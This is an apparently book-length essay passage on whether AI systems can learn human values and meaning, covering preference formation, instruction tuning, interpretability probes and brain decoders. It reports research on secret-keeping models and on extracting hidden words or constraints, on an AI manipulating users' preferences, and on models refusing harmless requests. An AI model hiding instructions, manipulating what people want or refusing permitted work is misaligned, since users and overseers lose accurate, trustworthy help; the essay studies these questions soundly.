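How much a machine needs to know about values also depends on what it can do. A voice-controlled lift can obey "third floor" perfectly without knowing anything about human life, because it can only go up or down. A human driver can go wrong in more ways, and the Outcome Pump can go wrong in almost any way. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes at length a 1984 passage in which Marvin Minsky makes this point, warning that the more methods we leave open to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. So Bensinger's suspicion is hardly plausible for a lift and very plausible for a superintelligence, even if both receive the same order.

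Asking questions reduces what the machine has to know in advance. A taxi driver who can't tell which of two stations the passenger means can just ask. This works well when there are few options and a mistake is easy to reverse. It works less well for a machine whose plan has thousands of side effects, because the machine has to decide which ones to mention, and that requires some idea of what people care about. The AI in the hospital could ask about every patient, but then the manager would be making all the decisions she had wanted to delegate.

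### Whether people have preferences to find

Inverse reward design assumes that there is a true objective for the machine to recover. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward function as something the designer knows implicitly. Minsky doubted that people know their goals this way. He wrote that "our goals themselves are ambiguous," though we tell ourselves that we know what we want and just can't express it clearly.

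Many psychologists think people construct preferences when they have to choose, rather than simply recalling them. The experiment with social security numbers is some evidence for this, since it's hard to believe that anyone had a settled price for chocolate that depended on those digits. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over which gambles it is rational to take, then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. A machine would have recorded different preferences for those participants depending on whether it asked before or after the argument, and it isn't obvious which would have been correct.

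The essay *Secrets of the eliminati* applies this idea to the fear of death. It considers someone who would run out of a burning building but has no interest in cryonics, which means having one's body frozen after death in the hope of later revival. The essay proposes that she has separate tendencies, which she may or may not bring into line when she reflects on them, rather than a single value for death that guides every decision. It therefore rejects the argument that running from fire shows she fears death and so ought to want cryonics, as well as the reverse argument that her lack of interest in cryonics shows she doesn't fear death and needn't run. One reader replied that he predicts other people by supposing that they have preferences, and that he would stop only if someone gave him a method that worked better. That is a good reason to keep the concept of preferences for everyday use,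 but a weaker reason to expect it to hold up in the unfamiliar choices that a superintelligence might offer.

Preference, like jade, may also not be a natural kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the word: being disposed to choose one option, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. A smoker who is trying to quit may take a cigarette and enjoy it while judging that she would do better without it. A person may also have no ranking of her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good.

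They suggest modelling human decisions in three steps. First, a person evaluates the options separately by each concept that matters to her, such as freedom and security. Next, she weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, which may leave some options unranked. Then she decides. A machine that recorded only her decision to stay would have no record of her reasons, and it could easily make a wrong prediction about what she would do if the risk of poverty were smaller or the other country held elections.

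If this model is right, Bensinger's third point also holds in reverse. To predict what someone would prefer in a new situation, a machine needs to know how she applies concepts like freedom, health and honesty, which is part of knowing what those words mean to her. Route B would then include much of the problem of meaning, as route A includes much of the problem of preference. This overlap is to be expected if Davidson and Lewis are right that an interpreter has to work out meanings and desires together. It also weakens Bensinger's case for preferring route B, because neither route would let programmers avoid the hardest part of the other.

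*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. If a machine asks someone whether she would like a relaxing or an adventurous holiday, the question may lead her to want one of them. The paper argues that an AI whose success depends only on satisfying stated preferences can succeed by changing what people want, and that this measure can't distinguish it from an AI that respects their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proposed testing for manipulation by checking whether the machine pushes people into situations where they act badly by their own reward functions. But applying this test requires already knowing those reward functions.

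The order at the end of route A, "Satisfy my preferences", is therefore unusually hard to interpret. It might refer to what the speaker chooses, what she likes or what she judges best, either now or after years of living with the machine. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that because people's preferences are incoherent and conflict with other people's, a powerful machine could probably satisfy more desires by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. The speaker would surely deny that she meant this. To know that in advance, the machine would have to know that she values some things more than being satisfied.

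## What language models learn from text

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English commands in a simulated world of coloured blocks. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, the program worked out which block "it" referred to before moving its simulated arm. If there were several pyramids and the user told it to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant.

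Winograd programmed all of this by hand. He gave SHRDLU a grammar, a record of where every object was, and code that turned each word into part of a search or a goal. This worked because a world of blocks contains so little that he could anticipate almost any request. Nobody has written comparable code for a phrase like "well enough to leave hospital".

Developers of language models write a training procedure instead, and the network acquires its grasp of words from examples.

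### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to any sequence of words. As Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains, it can do this one word at a time:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that could come next. The training program measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the real next word. Suppose the passage is "the cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.2. The error is 1.61. The program then slightly adjusts the network's values to make "mat" more probable in that position. If the probability rose to 0.5, the error would fall to 0.69. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text, which nobody has to label because it already contains each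 next word.

Counting which words follow which wouldn't work for long passages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences, so nearly every sequence in a new text will be one the model wasn't trained on. A neural network handles new sequences better because it represents words as lists of numbers called embeddings, and what it learns about "dog" also affects its predictions about "puppy". Its later layers adjust these lists to the context, so "play" gets one list in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

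Predicting text well requires many types of knowledge. A model must have stored a fact to continue "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", and it must have learned some French to continue a request to translate "sea otter" into French. It can also predict a story about a house fire more easily if it has learned that people want their mothers to come out alive.

Training a network to predict text avoids the problem in Bensinger's first point, that a seed can't learn English by obeying an English sentence. The training program uses sentences as examples for the network to predict, so the network can learn from a sentence without obeying it, and before it can interpret it.

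### From continuing text to following instructions

A model that has only learned to continue text may not do what it is told. In an example that OpenAI published in 2022, its model GPT-3 received a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since such a request might well come from a list of exercises. The model lacked something like Stenius's rule for commands, that the hearer should make the content true.

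Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, added the missing behaviour in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these, still by next-word prediction. This step is called instruction tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's own responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
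3. The language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where it stood after the first step.

The reward model turns its scores into predictions with the same formula that programs use to infer preferences from choices, such as tea over coffee. Its programmers must therefore also assume that people tend to choose what they think is better.

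After this training, people preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion adjustable values to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The trained models also followed some instructions in languages other than English, although very few of the training examples were in those languages. So they seem to have learned something more general than how to respond to the instructions they had seen.

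Thirteen thousand prompts is tiny compared with the text GPT-3 had already been trained on. This suggests that the first stage of training supplied most of the understanding and that the later steps taught the model to use it to follow commands. Schüle likewise thinks human feedback mainly controls a model's output and doesn't much change how it represents language. He points out that earlier GPT models without such training had similar abilities with meaning.

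A modern assistant learns first to predict words, then to imitate good answers, and then to earn higher scores. These objectives differ, but at each stage a program adjusts the parameters of the same network to reduce an error or increase a score. Nobody designed a separate procedure for nouns, orders or values. This makes the assistant close enough to a single learner to test whether one learner develops one code.

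### How well models now follow instructions

IFBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether models obey precise instructions of types that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. A program checks the answers against 58 kinds of constraint, such as making sentences match in length or putting a keyword in an exact position. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute that created IFBench, published a comparison of models' IFBench scores with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured the IFBench scores and produces the index.

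| Model | IFBench score (%) | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between 54.3 and 58.6 | 57 |

Two versions of xAI's Grok had the top scores, 82.9% and 81.3%. In a later ranking on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, Grok 4.3 is first with 83.3%, followed by an older Grok and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%.

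Claude Opus 4.7 matched two rivals in general ability but scored about 15 to 23 points lower on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to developers' heavy focus on training models to code and use software tools, because progress in those areas rarely improves instruction-following. If he is right, a single training method can teach a model to follow instructions, but it doesn't automatically do so as the model becomes more capable.

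These scores are a narrow measure of understanding. A person who perfectly understands the instruction "never begin two consecutive words with the same letter" may still break it by accident. A model that scores 100% might still do badly with the order to rescue someone's mother, because the scoring program can count words but can't check whether an answer respects what the speaker left unsaid.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

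Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. A system trained only on text receives the expressions without what the speakers intended by them.

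In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict which messages follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and begins answering one speaker, A, in place of the other. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus can reply convincingly with a compliment. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

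This was a poor forecast of what machines would be able to write. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it gave useless answers, but current models can give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas developers train models on a large share of everything people have written, including a lot about bears and sticks. But good advice doesn't refute the main argument, because Bender and Koller can say that A supplies the meaning when she reads the reply.

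They also limited the argument to systems that learn from text alone. Developers now also train models on human ratings, and often on pictures or on whether code runs. Each of these gives a model some evidence about how words relate to things outside the text, so the argument may no longer apply to the systems people use.

### Meaning from roles, communities and functions

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role, which depends on how a mind's internal states relate to one another. On their view, a system can mean something without a connection to objects. People understand many words that refer to no concrete thing. They understand "prime number", for example, by knowing how it connects to division, factors and other numbers, since there is no object to see or touch. Piantadosi and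 Hill conclude that settling whether a model understands requires looking at how its internal states relate, and that a description of its training is not enough.

This is a version of the inferential role theory that Harman and Block defended, and it faces the same Twin Earth objection. A network trained on what people on Earth wrote before anyone knew chemistry could be identical to one trained on the same kind of writing from Twin Earth, even though the first group was writing about water and the second about XYZ. If a word's meaning is only its role inside the network, "water" means the same thing in both networks.

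In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the history of a model's training text can connect its words to things in the world. People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who has heard only one claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano still refers to him when she repeats it, even if the claim is false, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who knew him. A model's training text has the same kind of history, which connects "Peano" to Peano and "water" to water. If ants happened to trace "Peano" in sand, the marks would refer to nobody, because they would have no such history.

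On this view, the octopus too might have been talking about bears, though it knew hardly anything about them. It is still uncertain whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. On the usual account, people inherit the reference of a name by intending to use it as others do, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. So Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that the history of the text may be enough for a model's words to refer.

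A third reply draws on the idea of biological function. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggested in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training on human ratings can connect a model's internal states to the world. If people rate answers partly by whether they are true, training keeps the states that help to produce true answers, much as natural selection kept the signals that led frogs to food. On this account, the later stages of training matter more to meaning than Schüle allows, and meaning depends on what the raters reward, which may be what they believe or like to hear.

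Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that systems like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what these systems visibly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They reject the inference that a system doesn't understand because it only predicts the next word, since describing a mechanism doesn't show what it can't do, and people are also made of parts that understand nothing. The claim about understanding seems the easiest to defend. Experiments on what models prefer, rather than what they can say, make the claim about desires harder to assess.

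None of these replies shows a programmer how a model stores what it has learned. A model might use "harm" with exactly the meaning we give it and still store that meaning in a form that nobody can find.

### Whether the learner has produced one code

Everything in a neural network consists of numbers, just as everything on a disk consists of ones and zeros, so every language model has a single code in a weak sense. A decoder would need a single code in a stronger sense, where learning to read one type of content helps with reading the others, as learning the letters in one English book helps with reading the next.

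Researchers often test this with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds the results. Training sets the weights so that the total is high when some condition holds and low otherwise. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If two types of content share a format, a probe trained on one should work on the other, or probes trained separately on each should at least have similar directions.

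In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts whether it will follow an instruction. They took five types of simple instruction, such as including certain keywords, avoiding them, or ending with a set sentence. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, and used a program to check whether each response complied. They probed activations from four models with about 4 to 13 billion parameters.

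A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on tasks that weren't in their training data, using the activation just before the model wrote its first word. When the researchers left one type of instruction out of training and tested the probes on it, average scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. Training on 25 types instead of five didn't solve the problem.

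Pushing activations along the successful direction raised the compliance rate from 58% to 64% in one model and by 2 to 4 points in the others, whereas random pushes lowered compliance. Rephrasing a prompt moved activations along this direction more than changing the instruction's difficulty did.

Heo and colleagues conclude that a network may represent different types of instruction with different geometries. This is plausible, but their probes predicted whether the model would follow a command, not the command's content. A model may omit a required word for one reason and fail to stop at the right sentence for another, even if it represents both instructions in the same way. A probe trained on several types at once could also have scored well by recognising the type and learning how often the model fails at it, which wouldn't help with a new type. The result is therefore good evidence against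 a general signal that the model is about to comply, and weaker evidence about how models store instructions.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) compared activations for the same questions with and without a sentence telling the model to think step by step. It found that adding the instruction gave the same question a distinct representation. But any extra sentence might do that, and the instruction could still be represented in the same format as the question.

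### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model usually refuses when it classifies a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the classification from the refusal in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Researchers read activations in language models at two points: the last word of the user's request and the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. The most useful cases were harmless requests that a model refused by mistake. For example, a model may refuse to explain "how to kill the lights in my room" because of the word "kill". At the last word of such requests, the activations mostly resembled those for other harmless requests, but after the closing markers they resembled those for requests the model refuses. The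 model seems to have represented the request as harmless and then refused it anyway.

The researchers then calculated a direction for each. At the first point, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. At the second, they subtracted the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones. In one model the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse it. In the Llama 3 model, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and adding the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

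To test whether the two directions did different things, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judged a request harmful therefore had to give the answer that normally signals agreement. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions don't carry the same judgement.

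This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers changed the activations and saw opposite effects. It shows that a model can hold a judgement about a request separately from its tendency to refuse. But Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction mostly encodes superficial signals of refusal. If so, they have separated a judgement from a tendency to produce signs of refusal, and have not shown that the model uses different formats for two kinds of judgement. Their finding that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk is more relevant to that question, since it suggests that no single direction represents "harmful" equally well in every case.

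### Reading preferences from activations

Researchers have also tried to read what a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models many pairs of outcomes, taken from a list of 500, and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and chose these numbers to fit the model's choices:

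P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They take this as evidence that the models contain representations of utility.

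A probe could partly predict how a language model ranks outcomes without finding a representation of the model's evaluations. The text of an outcome shows whether it concerns a parrot or a war, and a probe that detects the topic can predict the usual ranking. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. It compares the probe with a separate program that is given only the text, and checks whether the probe's output changes when the model's evaluation of the same task changes.

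A model may also not have a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare items within four lists of 50: jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, cities and radioactive isotopes. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking but applies it unreliably, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

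Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent by itself. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Their statistical model often predicted the choices better with several rankings than with one. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 in Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 in a version of DeepSeek-R1, though tests on artificial data showed that the method becomes less accurate at around five.

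They interpret this as a plurality of values, which models might pick up from text by millions of people who disagree. But the same thing happened with facts. One model appeared to use nearly five rankings of American cities by population, when only one is correct. Shifting guesses explain that better than competing values do, and they may explain some of the moral inconsistency too. The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' results may also be smaller than it looks. The largest models they tested were probably more consistent than the seven in the later experiment, and choosing between a parrot and a war is easier than choosing between two pedestrians.

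Even a consistent preference ranking may have little to do with what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and these predicted 94% of new choices on average. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant summary, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was on offer. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

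The models could have done better work. When the researchers directly asked them to make an effort, the resulting text won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In these experiments a command affected the quality of the work and a preference didn't, although the same network had learned to respond to both. Models' preferences do sometimes matter. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described later actions much better than the preferences models stated.

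An AI ordered to "Satisfy my preferences" would need to represent the speaker's preferences, which may differ from its own. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested how well language models estimate people's preferences. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for one coat and £20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay £10 to swap the £20 coat for the £30 one. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers to such questions. This inconsistency might be a weakness in the models or, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might argue, a sign that people don't have a utility function to report.

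### Facts and values in the same network

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of moral, normative and descriptive sentences. Adding one direction to the activations made a model evaluate both sentences in a pair more favourably. The effect appeared for all three types in every model, and was typically 70% to 150% of the original difference between the two sentences. These models therefore seem to evaluate moral and non-moral content partly in the same way, which is evidence against a completely separate code for each.

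The same experiments found another direction for a sentence's category. Adding this direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points when the model completed a phrase about what the sentence was "a matter of". It had no special effect on the moral pairs when the model judged the sentence instead. Labelling something as a moral matter and approving of it appear to be different operations in these networks.

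Within morality, directions are only partly shared. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for the directions of six moral "foundations", broad concerns such as respect for authority. In the layers where the measurements were stable, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 to 0.27. They were clearly distinct but still related, since unrelated directions would have a similarity close to 0. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the direction also depends on the examples used to find it. A moral direction calculated from fables had a similarity of 0.53 to one pooled from several sources, while a direction from everyday moral judgements had a similarity of only 0.36.

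Judging by these numbers, a model seems to use distinct but related formats for moral judgements, instructions and facts. The separation could partly be an effect of the method, because linear probes may miss a common format that isn't encoded as directions.

Still, one way of training has given the same networks facts, a sensitivity to commands, judgements of harm and something like preferences, and researchers keep having to look for these in different places. One learner can acquire many types of content without storing them all in one format. Bensinger could therefore be right that content comes in many encodings but wrong to expect that programmers would have to solve a separate problem to teach each type. Checking what the network has learned does involve separate problems. For example, someone who had found the direction for harmfulness in one of Zhao and colleagues' models would have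 to look elsewhere to predict whether the model was about to refuse.

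## Attempts to build one decoder for every internal state

With a decoder that could read any internal state, researchers wouldn't need to search separately for harm, refusal and each kind of instruction. Bensinger doubted that a single, simple algorithm could do this for brains. Researchers have since built programs that turn brain scans into sentences, and others that answer questions in English about a network's activations. Whether these programs are evidence against his view depends on how many types of content a single program can read and how simple that program is.

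### From brain scans to sentences

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow at many thousands of points in the brain. Each scan is a list of numbers, x, and a language model's embedding of a sentence is another list, y. A decoder learns to get from x to y. In the simplest kind, every number in the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the scan:

ŷ = Wx

Training chooses the weights W that make the following total as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the training scans:

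Σ‖y − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the decoder less likely to fit noise. For a new scan, the program calculates ŷ and looks for text with a similar embedding.

Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) expressed the ambition to read any meaning from brain activity in the title of their paper, *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*. Early language decoders could identify single words and short paragraphs, according to Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*. In 2023, Tang and colleagues went further and used fMRI scans of people listening to speech to guide a language model as it generated text. But fMRI tracks blood flow, which changes slowly. Each scan therefore reflects all the words from a period of several seconds, so this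 method can't identify individual words precisely, as d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*.

Tang and colleagues relied on the brain's response to language, while *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used video clips. Six people watched the clips in a scanner, and a linear decoder learned to predict, from their brain activity, the embeddings of captions that other people had written for the clips. To turn a prediction into text, the program starts from a meaningless placeholder. A language model suggests words to add or substitute, and the program keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the prediction. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a sentence.

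Matching these sentences against 100 videos identified the right one about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The decoders had learned only from people watching videos, but they also worked when people recalled them. For the best subjects, they identified the recalled video nearly 40% of the time. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference, so the decoders weren't just picking up words that people said to themselves.

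The language model might supply the structure of a fluent sentence, with only the vocabulary coming from the brain. Horikawa tested this by shuffling the words in the descriptions, since word order affects the embedding ("a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" have different ones). The original descriptions matched the predictions from the brain better than the shuffled ones. A decoder trained on shuffled captions produced incoherent text, even though the same language model was suggesting the words. The language model therefore can't have supplied all the structure. But the videos showed mostly ordinary scenes, so it is unclear how the program would describe an unusual one, such as a man biting a dog.

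If the brain has a single code for scenes, it should use that code whether someone sees a scene or reads about it. Nikolaus and colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of six people as each saw more than 8,000 photographs and short captions, one at a time. They trained one decoder on both kinds of scan and measured how often its prediction was closer to the right item than to a wrong one, where chance is 50%. It averaged 81.9%, compared with 78.2% for decoders trained only on photographs and 72.5% for decoders trained only on captions. Decoders trained only on captions scored 73.3% on photographs, and those trained only on photographs scored 68% on captions. This transfer is good evidence that the brain uses partly the same code for pictures and sentences.

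With 70 candidates, a score of 82% still leaves an average of about a dozen wrong items closer to the prediction than the right one. The decoder correctly matched a train and a person eating pizza, but it also matched a teddy bear with pizza. The participants had to say whether each picture or caption matched the one before it. This may have led them to imagine the scenes they read about, in which case some of the shared code could be an effect of the task.

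D'Ascoli and colleagues tried to decode single words from electrical and magnetic recordings, which are fast enough to track individual words. They combined recordings of 723 people reading or listening in Dutch, English or French, and counted a success when the right word was among a decoder's ten best guesses out of 250. On the best sets of recordings, linear decoders succeeded about 6% of the time, barely above the 4% expected by chance. A deep neural network reached up to 37%. Its best guesses for "night" included "evening" and "bed", which suggests that it had learned something about meaning. But when people were reading, it also confused long words with unrelated long words, so it was partly decoding what the words looked like. The network has a separate layer for each participant, so it needs further training before it can decode recordings from anyone new.

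| Decoder | People | Task | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horikawa, watched videos | 6 | Identify the video among 100 | About 50% | 1% |
| Horikawa, recalled videos | 6 | Identify the video among 100 | Nearly 40% in the best subjects | 1% |
| Nikolaus and colleagues, photographs and captions | 6 | Prefer the right item to a wrong one | 81.9% | 50% |
| Nikolaus and colleagues, imagined scenes | 6 | Prefer the right scene to a wrong one | 72.5% | 50% |
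| d'Ascoli and colleagues, words | 723 | Have the right word in the top 10 of 250 | Up to 37% | 4% |

### Requests, names and wants

All of these scores are for decoding scenes and words. To read a command from someone's brain, an AI would also have to detect whether the person is asking for something or just naming it, since the word "water" can be used for either.

Egorova, Shtyrov and Pulvermüller (2016), in *Brain basis of communicative actions in language*, looked for this difference by showing 18 people videos of two people at a table covered with objects. One person asks either "What are these called?" or "What can I get you?", and the other names five of the objects. The names produced more activity in several areas associated with action, including the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain, when they were requests. When they were only names, they produced slightly more activity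 in one area associated with linking words to objects, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

The difference also appears early. In *Early and parallel processing of pragmatic and semantic information in speech acts*, Egorova, Shtyrov and Pulvermüller (2013) used electrical recordings and found that responses to names and requests diverged about 120 milliseconds after the word began, at least as early as the first signs that the brain was processing the word's meaning. This timing may not count against the idea that a hearer first works out a sentence's content and then adds its force. The words were identical, so only the context could show which was a request, and listeners may have known that before the word began.

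These are differences between averages, but a decoder has to infer from one person's response whether that person heard a request. The averages suggest that the brain contains information a decoder could use. A more informative experiment would train a decoder to recognise "water" used as a name and then test it on "water" used as a request. If the brain encodes the content the same way in both cases, the decoder should transfer, much as decoders trained on captions transferred to photographs.

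Preferences are harder to decode because it is harder to label scans with them. Horikawa's annotators were told to describe what was visible in the videos and leave out their emotional reactions, and the decoded descriptions rarely mention emotions. Training on captions that include emotions might produce a decoder that mentions them. But to train a decoder of preferences, someone has to label each scan with what the person wanted, and what people choose or say isn't enough to establish that, as with the tea-drinker who might want coffee.

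### Asking questions about activations

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can record every number exactly and change any of them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used this access to train language models to answer questions about activations.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, the target model. A researcher runs the target on some text and saves its activations. The researcher then gives the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text is positive in tone. At an early layer of the oracle, the program changes the activation h at each placeholder by adding a saved activation v:

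h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the program rescales v to the length of h before adding it. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the program adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). It would get the same result if v were (0, 2), because only v's direction affects the result. The rescaling lets one oracle handle activations of very different sizes, but it discards any information in those sizes.

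Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. The instructions might tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, for instance.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true.
- Passages in which the oracle has to predict up to 20 words or parts of words that came just before or after the text behind the activations. These made up about 60% of the examples, and nobody had to label them.

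They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word in a guessing game but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. Another model received a hidden constraint on its answers and obeyed it without revealing it. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. Asking a model to complete a message that began with words like "The secret is", which doesn't involve examining its internals, worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

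The third secret was the user's gender. Oracles with the same training could therefore recover a word, a fact about a person and an instruction, although that training included no activations from the secret-keeping models. These oracles come closer than the brain decoders to what Bensinger doubted. But the researcher specifies the type of content to look for in the question, so a correct answer to "What instruction is the model following?" doesn't show that an oracle could tell an instruction from a fact without that help.

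In such results, an oracle might only be recovering the text that went into the target model. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. They ran each model on a sentence containing only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The answers weren't in the input, so the oracles must have found some of them in the activations.

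They were still wrong most of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues say the oracles often answer even when they have little evidence. The question can also suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle may answer yes because the question makes it plausible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could change the scores by 10%. When they asked one why a model had answered a query about electronic locks as it did, the oracle made up a reason about memorable brand names.

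### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder does not need the question. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation in fewer than 500 words or parts of words. The reconstructor then tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstruction will be inaccurate.

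Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success with this score:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average of all activations. If guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

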